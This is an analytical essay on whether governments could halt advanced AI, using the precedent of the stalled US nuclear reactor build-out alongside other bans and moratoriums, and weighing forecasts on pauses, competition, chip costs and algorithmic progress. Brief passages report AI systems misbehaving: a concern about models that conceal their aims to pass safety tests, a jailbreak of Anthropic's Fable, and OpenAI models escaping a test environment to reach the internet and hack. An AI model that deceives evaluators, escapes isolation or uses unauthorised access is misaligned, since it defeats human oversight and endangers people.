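# Would Democracies or Authoritarian States Halt Advanced AI? The Precedent of Nuclear Power

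## What it would mean to halt a technology

Governments have banned some technologies and restricted others so tightly that hardly anyone kept building them. Predictions differ on whether governments will do either to advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work cheaply, or to the systems leading up to it. People on both sides keep citing the same precedent, the construction of nuclear power stations in the United States.

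In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors, issued a construction permit for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. It approved no further construction until February 2012, when it voted to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012). Utilities finished many reactors in between, but all under permits from 1978 or earlier. Shearon Harris opened in 1987 after nine years of construction, according to EEPower's *After 14 Years, Nuclear Reactor Comes Online in Georgia* (2023). Builders started Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in 1973, and it opened in 2016. The first of the new Vogtle reactors entered service in July 2023, ending a 45-year period after Shearon Harris in which nobody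 in the United States had started a reactor and brought it into operation.

Someone who heard this forecast in 1978 would have struggled to believe it. Five years earlier the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator's predecessor, had projected that reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. (The actual share has hovered around a fifth since the late 1980s.) No nuclear war, economic collapse or other catastrophe followed, though a listener would naturally have expected one. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, but that was after the last permit, and it was an industrial accident, far smaller than the kind of disaster the forecast seems to imply. The economy kept growing, other industries kept inventing things, and building a reactor remained legal throughout.

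American reactor building stopped without a disaster or a world government. This matters for AI because many people assume that only something that drastic could stop a technology with so much money behind it. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on what kind of halt it was and how much an AI model resembles a reactor.

### Bans, moratoriums and de facto bans

An outright ban makes an activity a crime with no end date. Human reproductive cloning is the standard example. Under Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, which is still in force, anyone who intentionally places a cloned human embryo in the body of a human or an animal faces up to 15 years in prison, even if the embryo could not have survived. *Human Cloning Policies*, a tally by the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, lists about 46 countries with a formal ban, less than a quarter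 of the total. A European protocol against cloning human beings took effect in March 2001, and the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications.

No binding global treaty backs these laws. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, describes how the UN General Assembly spent four years trying to agree on one, but states were divided over whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. In 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since, but this is weak evidence that a ban on AI could work without global enforcement, because far more people would have much to gain from breaking it. Langlois notes that even people who favour human cloning in principle mostly agree that it would be unsafe to attempt now.

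A moratorium is an official suspension of an activity, with or without an end date. In 2001, New Zealand's government froze applications to release genetically modified (GM) organisms into the environment, to give itself time to rewrite the rules. Parliament set the freeze to lapse automatically by law on 29 October 2003, as the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *Managing Genetic Modification* (2003) explains. It lapsed on schedule. The environment minister announced that strict new rules on releases would take effect at midnight, when the freeze ended (Scoop, *New GM legislation in force as moratorium expires*, 2003).

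New Zealand's moratorium had an end date, but others last until a condition is met. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment that spliced genes into bacteria or viruses until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One type could have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins; the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted about seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously,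 that the work should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. It helped that the 1974 paper had called for this meeting, because a body was then ready to decide whether researchers could go ahead.

A legislature can keep postponing the end of a moratorium. Swiss voters approved a moratorium on growing GM crops in 2005, and it was due to expire at the end of 2010. Parliament has extended it several times since, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs to the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety (SECB). The five-year pause is now set to last twenty-five years, without anyone having had to propose a permanent ban.

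The Swiss case borders on an indefinite halt, which here means a stop with no fixed end date, though not necessarily a permanent one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) counts legal restrictions as an indefinite pause if they delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a hands-off policy and have no fixed, predictable expiry. Ten years of slow progress would not qualify if progress would have been slow anyway.

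The last kind is the de facto ban, where the rules leave an activity legal but make it too costly or slow to pursue. England had one on onshore wind farms from 2015 to 2024. The UK government's *Policy statement on onshore wind* (2024), which uses the term, describes two planning tests that applied to wind turbines and to no other energy project. With narrow exceptions, a turbine could go up only in an area that a local plan had already marked as suitable, and only if the developer could show that the community supported it. In practice, planners often took any opposition as proof that support was lacking. Full Fact's *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending ‘ban’ on* (2024) quotes the previous government's admission that one person's objection had sometimes been enough. Applications and approvals fell substantially, although developers built a few turbines. A new government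 scrapped both tests in July 2024, with immediate effect.

American reactor building is usually placed in this last class too, though it is disputed whether regulation caused the stall or whether high costs and weak demand would have caused it anyway. The English case is clearer, since two footnotes in a planning document imposed most of the restriction and one decision could delete them. A de facto ban made up of hundreds of separate requirements would be much harder to undo, if only because no single official could repeal them all at once.

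### Development, release and use

Halts differ in what they stop as well as in how firmly they stop it. A government can restrict development, which for AI means research and the training of new models. It can restrict release, when a company offers a model to the public. Or it can leave both unrestricted and forbid particular uses, such as companion chatbots for children.

The biological cases show that a government can ban some uses of a technology while allowing others. Reuters (2001) reported that New Zealand's government confirmed its freeze on commercial GM releases on the same day it said it would lift a 16-month ban on field trials. Swiss farmers may not grow GM crops commercially, but researchers may run field trials and shops may sell approved GM food. In Australia, a scientist with the right licence may create a cloned human embryo and study it for up to 14 days, but would face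 prison for implanting it in a womb.

The training and use of AI can likewise be restricted separately, because training takes place inside a company, before there are customers to protect. A rule on consumer AI, meaning services such as chatbots and companion apps offered to the general public, need not slow the next training run. A company barred from selling a model can still use it internally, including for research on the model's successor. Conversely, a halt to training would leave every existing model in service, much as 104 American reactors were still running in 2012 after three decades without a new construction permit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now treats training and use as separate decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, a separate pause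 on general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve, and a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger, argues that over a longer period, limits on deployment can stifle development too. Technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them. Reactors followed that pattern until about 1970, when construction slowed and engineers lost the chance to learn by building. An AI company that could not sell its models would similarly have less money to train new ones. AI Impacts is unsure how strong this effect would be, since work on dangerous systems might advance with very little deployment.

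The United States stopped building nuclear power stations, which is closer to halting the release of AI models than to halting research on them. Anyone who uses this precedent to forecast a halt in frontier development, the training of models more capable than any that exist, has to explain how a stall in release would also stall development.

### What a reactor is, and what it takes to train a model

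In the core of a fission power plant, neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing heat and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Water carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly, but the fuel keeps giving off heat long afterwards. If cooling fails, the core can melt and release radioactive material. A thick steel and concrete shell around the reactor, called the containment, is designed to keep that material in. Much of nuclear regulation aims to ensure that the cooling never fails and that the containment holds if it does. The new Vogtle reactors, for instance, can cool themselves for three days without operator action.

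Each of Vogtle's two new reactors has a capacity of about 1,100 megawatts, enough for more than 500,000 homes and businesses. In 2012 the owners expected to spend $14 billion on the pair and to open them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration put the total cost above $30 billion. Until Vogtle, a utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend years and large sums on a reactor before it knew whether it could operate it. Vogtle was the first test of a combined licence. When its second new reactor opened, no other reactor was under construction in the country, according to the agency's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024).

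A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers. To train one, a company starts with numbers that produce gibberish and runs a program that adjusts them repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and then until it carries out tasks well. This takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Few firms can design such chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The chips sit in data centres, which power and cool them. Companies now plan their largest sites around a gigawatt or more of electricity, roughly the output of one Vogtle reactor. Training also depends on the small number of researchers and engineers who know how to keep a run of that size from going wrong.

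Frontier training, like a reactor, needs big, costly, stationary equipment that an inspector could find. But while a reactor under construction is unmistakable, AI Impacts points out that a data centre that trains an AI may look the same from outside as one that updates a search engine. A trained model is also much easier to reproduce than a reactor. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a second reactor costs a large fraction of what the first one did. And Barnett notes that the cost of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. A state that wanted to halt AI could therefore start with a list of data centres similar to the few dozen building sites it had to watch to halt reactors, but it would have to expect the list to grow.

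### The two questions about AI

For AI, the first question is whether a long halt is likely, either by law or by a slow build-up of rules. The second is which kind of state would impose it, a democracy or an authoritarian state, meaning one where voters cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections.

Heninger thinks that ordinary regulation could stall AI for decades, as he believes it stalled reactors. Barnett also considers an indefinite halt a serious possibility, but expects competition between countries to end it unless something like a world government maintained it. People also disagree about whether to attempt a halt. Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed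 by a serious attempt at a deal with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

People disagree about which kind of state would halt advanced AI first. Some expect it to be a democracy, because courts, local governments and frightened voters would all have a chance to block the technology. Others expect it to be an authoritarian state, because its government can act without asking anyone and has the most to fear from a technology it does not control. They often cite the rules China already imposes on consumer AI.

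## The case that regulation could stop AI for decades

In September 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite halt to advanced AI at somewhere between 10% and 50%. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* defines such a halt as a ten-year delay caused by regulation, so a delay that companies choose for themselves would not count. It defines advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 an hour. If companies left alone would have built such AI in 2030, a law that delayed it until 2038 would be two years too short to count.

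The range is so wide that almost no outcome could count against it, and Barnett does not derive it by counting past cases. The argument rests on three ways a halt could happen, each with a precedent in another technology.

The most direct way to stop advanced AI is to pass a law that forbids it. Legislatures could do so if people came to fear AI as widely as they now fear human cloning or the editing of genes that children inherit. A short moratorium could also become permanent, as in Germany, where a three-month suspension of nuclear power in 2011 led to a phase-out. Or rules could accumulate until they became a de facto ban. Barnett gives the example of American nuclear power, where capacity has been flat since about 1990. He thinks this is in part because regulators could keep tightening their requirements without any obvious limit. The tendency of safety rules to tighten and seldom loosen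 is known as the regulatory ratchet.

Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others became law. Barnett counts the 1974 pause on gene splicing among those that ended quickly, along with a 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The nuclear powers suspended above-ground tests in 1958 and signed a treaty against them in 1963, although the moratorium had collapsed by 1961, when the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history.

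### Why a temporary pause might not end

Barnett expects governments to extend a moratorium on AI by default. Suppose a company may release a new model only after proving it safe. Many researchers worry about a model that conceals its aims even under close examination, and such a model could pass every test. Barnett does not think anyone could meet the standard in six months, and doubts that decades would be enough, without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

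Lifting the moratorium would also become more frightening with time. While training was stopped, manufacturers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms, creating unused capacity known in the field as an overhang. Once the moratorium ended, companies could use all of it at once to train far more powerful models very quickly. Everyone would expect this jump, and it would be bigger after a longer pause. A government that had stopped AI because it was moving too fast would hesitate to let years of progress happen in a few months. By then the moratorium would also have gained supporters who might never have worried about losing control of AI, such as workers afraid for their jobs.

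The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the risks of AI for more than twenty years, gives procrastination as a further reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides to go in "in a minute" can make the same decision every minute. AI could be repeatedly delayed in a similar way even if everyone acted rationally. The people in charge of the decision will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they have a personal interest in waiting a few decades for safer AI. By then, fairly young and healthy successors will have the same interest in waiting. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent these repeated delays, unless one developer dominated the field or an international body had wide discretion over timing.

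How far any of this applies depends on the conditions for ending a moratorium. The gene-splicing pause was short because scientists only had to agree on precautions, not prove that the experiments were safe. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium on AI in the same 2023 debate as Barnett, came away mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant, according to *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate.

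In June 2026 the Trump administration set Anthropic a condition of the kind Barnett had in mind. Anthropic's model Fable was offline because of a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards, and the administration said it could return once the company had fixed the flaw. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, called this impossible, because any model skilled at writing secure code also has skills that help an attacker. Fable later returned to public use anyway. A standard that nobody can meet does not guarantee a long halt if officials will accept less.

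### Technologies that stalled for fifty years

Heninger replied to Barnett and others in October 2023. He agreed that a long halt was possible but disagreed that it would require anything dramatic, such as the worldwide police state that Barnett thought necessary to sustain one beyond a few decades. He argued that many technologies have stalled under ordinary governments while the rest of society carried on. Most of his evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years, which he considers a useful guide to a hundred-year pause but a poor guide to a thousand-year one.

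His explanation is that most new work in an industry comes from one or a few cities, where the skilled people, money and suppliers are, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears in another country. Copying an invention is much easier than creating one, because the designs are available and the benefits are clear. A government therefore has a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread. For AI, this is an argument for restricting training, before there is a model to copy.

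These are Heninger's main cases, with a rough account of what was at stake in each:

| Technology | What there was to gain | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Electricity, which coal and gas also supply | Regulation and cost, in disputed proportions |
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) | Less warming, but little to sell | Opposition from scientists and activists, without an explicit ban |
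| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Faster vaccines | Medical regulation in Western countries |
| Genetic modification of humans | Possible health benefits, a generation later | Law and taboo; China arrested the one researcher who did it |
| Cloning the best soldiers | Possibly a better army, some twenty years later | Laws against cloning, and no sign of demand |
| Biological weapons | Weapons of uncertain military value | Treaties and taboo, though the Soviet Union cheated |
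| Nuclear explosives for construction or spaceflight | Unclear | Nobody developed them beyond early work |
| Nuclear weapons | Military power that nothing else provides | Treaties slowed their spread, but about ten countries have them |

Heninger also mentions two less relevant cases. The Ming dynasty decided in the early 1400s to end its great ocean voyages, but he is unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology. The break-up of the American telephone monopoly in 1982 scattered the researchers at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, but it was not intended to prevent inventions.

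Very few items on the list are profitable technologies that a law stopped. Reactors were a large business, but building them stayed legal. Geoengineering has no obvious customer. Armies showed no sign of wanting cloned soldiers, and builders had cheaper ways to dig a canal than with nuclear bombs, so these two cases are weak evidence of what happens when a government forbids something people badly want. The law clearly mattered for human genetic modification and biological weapons. But the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it, which is a bad precedent for halting AI by treaty.

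The vaccine trials are the strongest example. A faster vaccine would have had enormous immediate value during the Covid pandemic, yet Western regulators allowed hardly any trials that infected volunteers on purpose. Russia and China loosened some of their rules and approved vaccines sooner, but Heninger notes that these were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. That supports his view that innovation does not simply move to wherever the rules are weakest. However, drug companies had another way to test vaccines, so the restriction delayed vaccines but did not prevent them.

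*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes a harder test, which considers only technologies that give their adopters a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else supplies. Nuclear power fails this test because other fuels do the same job, and human cloning fails because its benefits would take decades to arrive. Nuclear weapons pass, and many states built them. Heninger sees more restraint in the history of nuclear weapons: far fewer countries have them than could, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have roughly what the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s. Even so, advanced AI would not have been halted if ten countries had it.

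Heninger answers that officials do not know AI will bring such an advantage. They have only heard people claim it will, and they have heard such claims before. Project Excalibur was supposed to destroy dozens of Soviet missiles as they launched, but it proved infeasible. This was a fair point in 2023, but it is weaker now that officials can see for themselves what the models do, although this also gives them more to fear.

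Another limit of the list, which Heninger acknowledges, is that it includes only successes, so it shows that long halts happen but not how often. Most technologies face no ban, and he says that effective bans on frightening ones take a concerted effort. Barnett, in an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that societies regulate most technologies too heavily and that he can hardly name one they clearly regulate too little. A reader offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as counterexamples. Overregulating a technology is also far from halting it. American drug approval is slow and very expensive, but new drugs still come out.

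*Pause For Thought* gives a stronger example than most of Heninger's. Alexander points out that California has in effect banned building houses, which people a century ago would have said was impossible without a police state. Houses are profitable, millions of people want them, and they have no substitute, but the restriction has lasted because it works through ordinary local rules. However, it covers only one state, and developers can still build in others, such as Texas.

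### What a long halt would cost

Heninger and Barnett make fairly similar forecasts. As Heninger understands him, Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for fifty years, but the two disagree about whether this would be bad.

Barnett opposes a long pause. He accepts that a pause gives people time to do safety research and work out policy, but he argues that each extra year helps less than the one before, while the harm may well keep growing. People alive today would miss possible cures for ageing and disease, as well as wealth that some economic models put at several orders of magnitude above present levels. He would rather require AI companies to carry liability insurance and to get a licence before deploying powerful systems. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would consider even a global police state the lesser evil, but in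 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that.

Heninger regards a long halt as ordinary and tolerable. He thinks the nuclear stall probably slowed American growth, but not catastrophically. The information sector, including traditional media, made up about 5.5% of the American economy when he wrote. He expects other industries to keep improving, and thinks the typical person would probably be much richer in a hundred years even without advanced AI.

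Alexander is far gloomier than Heninger about a future without AI. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that if nobody ever built it, there was a better-than-even chance that within a century people would be dead, probably from engineered diseases, or living in a declining and badly governed society. Heninger agrees that these problems are real but thinks their probability is nowhere near 50%. Much of the disagreement over a halt depends on these forecasts, because fifty years of delay would seem disastrous to someone who expects a slow collapse without AI, but not to someone who expects a slightly poorer version of the present.

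Bostrom told UnHerd in November 2023 that he too had begun to worry about excessive caution. He feared that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, and that a permanent ban might follow. He still thought this unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier, and he wanted people to be somewhat more worried about AI than they were.

Bostrom's 2026 paper tries to estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile. It compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once lengthens the average life when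 (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to about 33%.

Waiting pays if safety research reduces the risk faster than people die in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. Starting from 20%, the best delay is about eight months; from 50%, it is a little over nine years. On these assumptions even a coin-toss chance of extinction would not quite justify a halt of the length Barnett forecasts. Bostrom also expects a pause to do the most good late, once a system exists that researchers can test, and sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow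 to berth".

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. The model includes only people alive now, and Bostrom said in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. Two decades earlier, he had also counted all future generations and found that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

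According to the paper, some pauses in AI development are more likely than others to become permanent. If a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it comes from a popular movement that has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable rather than from officials acting for practical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would be the most effective way to stop AI, but it also carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because work could not continue anywhere.

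### One disaster

In most of the arguments so far, rules build up gradually, but they could also come suddenly. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that a single large disaster, perhaps a cyberattack or an engineered disease, could turn the public against AI and bring on restrictive rules that stifle it. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans wanted more nuclear power, but by 1984, five years after the accident at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds were opposed. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that after Chernobyl in 1986 countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

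CNAS wants to prevent both the disaster and the reaction to it. The full article in Just Security recommends keeping experts in government to test advanced models, setting up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agreeing in advance how officials and companies would respond to a crisis. It presents these light measures as a way to avoid much heavier ones.

The American dates fit the argument poorly. The last reactor permit before the stall was issued before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the stall, though it may have prolonged it. An association between accidents and lost reactors does not show how much of the loss came from public fear and how much from problems the industry already had. Public opinion did turn, so the argument is more convincing as a claim about opinion than as a claim that one accident can halt a healthy industry.

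AI has not yet had an accident on that scale. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and carried out hacking. A later CNAS commentary called this a "warning shot" and the first publicly known incident of its kind. The incident was serious, but far less so than a reactor fire that spread fallout across Europe, so it is weak evidence of how the public would react to a catastrophe.

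### How the forecasts have changed

Barnett's emphasis has changed considerably. In 2023 he called an indefinite halt a serious possibility and used nuclear power to show how it might happen. By October 2025 he was a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and he and his colleagues wrote there that bans "only delay the inevitable". This does not strictly withdraw his earlier estimate of 10% to 50%, because a twelve-year delay would satisfy his 2023 definition. They also accepted that governments may be able to slow AI down, and they gave no new probability. But they dismissed nuclear power, one of the main precedents for the estimate, because it has good substitutes.

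Heninger never attached a number to his forecast, and he does not appear to have revised it.

Some sceptics have moved towards expecting restraint. James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster AI progress, had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it, given AI's promise, political polarisation and competition with China. By the summer of 2026 he allowed, in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026), that fear of AI systems improving themselves might lead to a slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a blunder but expects governments to try to "pace" AI before long, slowing development when institutions cannot cope and speeding it up when they can.

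In 2023 Barnett predicted that calls for regulation would grow louder as the models improved, and they have. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies, which seldom agree, all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). To become the halt that Barnett described, that slowdown would have to be required by law, have no end date and last for more than ten years.

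## The case that competition would defeat any halt

A law that met all these conditions in one country would still leave every other country free to continue developing advanced AI. Matthew Barnett thinks a long halt could well begin, but he expects competition between states to end it eventually. The argument is that advanced AI would bring great wealth and military power, which any state that abstained would give up. Since nobody has the authority to make every state abstain, at least one would continue, and the rest would resume once they saw it pulling ahead.

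*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares sustaining a pause to eliminating tax havens. Governments lose revenue when money moves to low-tax countries, so they have a strong interest in agreeing on a high minimum rate. Tax havens have survived several attempts to eliminate them because each one benefits from refusing to agree. Barnett thinks the reward for building advanced AI would be much greater, which would make a ban even harder to maintain.

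The comparison with tax havens explains a state's motive for hosting AI development better than its ability to do so. A small state can become a tax haven by rewriting its tax code, but an AI haven would need chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who is not Matthew Barnett. Tax havens cost other countries only money, whereas a government that thought a neighbour's AI might kill its own citizens would have a much better reason to use force.

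### What a state would give up

Matthew Barnett suggests that a country that defied a halt might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He bases this on economic models in which AI replaces human labour. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* starts from similar models and forecasts that growth will rise at least tenfold. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

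Suppose that one country with advanced AI grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. If it starts with a tenth of the world's output, it overtakes everyone else combined in a little over nine years, much as Barnett says. If it starts with a hundredth, it needs about twenty years, which gives the others a long time to respond. Barnett's claim therefore fits a large country better than a small one.

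As Heninger says, officials cannot be sure of these gains, and an official who expects AI to add one percentage point to growth has far less reason to break an agreement than one who expects it to add twenty-seven. A halt to frontier development would leave existing models in use, so a state would give up only what better models could add. One reader of the electricity essay argued that even if AI stopped improving in 2027, growth would still rise above 5% a year as companies adapted it to robots, though the essayist was very sceptical. If the reader is right, a state would give up fairly little by abstaining, but such a boom would also make the next model more tempting.

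The argument also assumes that whoever builds advanced AI will be able to control it. A government that expected to lose control would gain nothing by building it first. Peter Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own companies would probably also be worried enough to enforce a halt abroad. But governments may disagree about the danger, and a single capable state that felt confident of keeping control could break the halt.

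### Who could stop the others

Heninger points out that very few firms can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production, so a halt would need only a few to comply. Peter Barnett also notes that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature.

*The Closing Window* describes a halt that takes advantage of this. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and send new chips only there. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would make the agreement and bring in their allies, and economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few holdouts. Peter Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect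 nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

Heninger adds that a powerful state can enforce its law well beyond its borders. The US Justice Department had football officials from several countries arrested in Switzerland for corruption, partly on the grounds that they had used American banks.

Two governments might therefore do much of what Matthew Barnett assigns to a world government, but they would have to trust each other's inspections. Peter Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban or keep inspectors out of military data centres. A war between the United States and China would end the talks and give both more reason to want advanced AI.

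He also thinks a halt would have to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few chips can run a model that took many thousands of chips to train.

Heninger's argument that innovation seldom moves abroad is less reassuring for AI than for an industry with only one centre. The United States and China both already develop advanced AI, so an American ban would leave China's industry in place even if nobody moved there.

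### The price of chips

Matthew Barnett expects a halt to weaken as training gets cheaper, even if the leading powers agreed to it. In 2023 he suggested that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, a figure based on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation a human brain does. That much computation cost about $1 million at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about two and a half times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. If training costs fell in proportion, the same computation would now cost about $400,000.

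The 10²⁴ figure is a guess about how efficient training could become, so it does not mean that anyone could train human-level AI for $400,000. Peter Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that frontier models in 2025 used 10 to 100 times as many operations.

In Matthew Barnett's hardware example, an international ban raises the cost of making chips by 1,000%, to eleven times the old level. If prices then halve every *T* years, they return to the old level after *T* × log₂ 11 years, or about 3.5 × *T*. At the historical pace he uses, one halving every two to three years, this takes roughly seven to ten years. The table adds two rates that Epoch AI measured more recently.

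| How fast chips improve for the same money | Time to cancel an elevenfold price rise |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.7 years (average for 2023 to 2025) | 6 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 7 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 10 years |
| 6% a year (early 2023 to mid-2024) | 41 years |
| No improvement | Never |

The calculation's main assumption is that chips keep improving at their usual pace under the ban. Epoch AI found that improvement was slow until mid-2024, then became very fast as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. If a ban prevented the next generation, price alone could therefore sustain it for decades.

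Matthew Barnett's assumption depends largely on whether chip manufacturers would still have customers. Buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. If a ban drove most of these buyers away, manufacturers would have much less money to develop better chips. But the milder halt that Peter Barnett proposes would let people keep using existing models, so manufacturers would keep many of their customers and the assumption would be more realistic.

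The example also assumes that the extra cost a ban adds to training stays fixed, although governments could tighten the ban as chips improved. Even if better chips offset that extra cost, frontier training would only return to its price before the ban, which few companies could afford.

### Cheaper ways to train

Better training methods could undo a ban faster than cheaper chips could. In 2023 Matthew Barnett cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, better methods would offset an elevenfold rise in chip prices in a little over two and a half years.

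Recent estimates for language models are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold annual fall would offset the price rise in just over a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high-end estimate that the requirement halves every two months, which would offset the rise in seven months.

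The evidence is "pretty shoddy", according to the Epoch AI newsletter, and the ranges in published studies run from almost no progress to 300-fold a year. The estimates also measure how little computation developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. One way is to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. Under a global halt nobody would have a stronger model to learn from, so progress beyond the frontier would probably be slower than these figures suggest. But some of the studies try to exclude such copying and still find very fast progress.

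Progress at the frontier has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the errors OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did between 2022 and 2025. Both bigger training runs and better methods reduce these errors, so the finding does not show what a developer short of chips could achieve.

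Matthew Barnett thinks that most improvements in AI methods come from small experiments and freely shared ideas. If so, a limit on chips would barely slow those improvements. Peter Barnett checked this against 36 techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, a standard AI chip. This estimate probably understates what research takes, because it leaves out failed and unpublished experiments. The computing requirements were also roughly doubling each year. On that trend, the median new technique would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

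Heninger, by contrast, expects that methods would improve far more slowly once money and talent left for other industries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives him some support. It describes an experiment with small models of two kinds, the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its advantage was greater in larger training runs, so its full value would have been hard to see in small ones.

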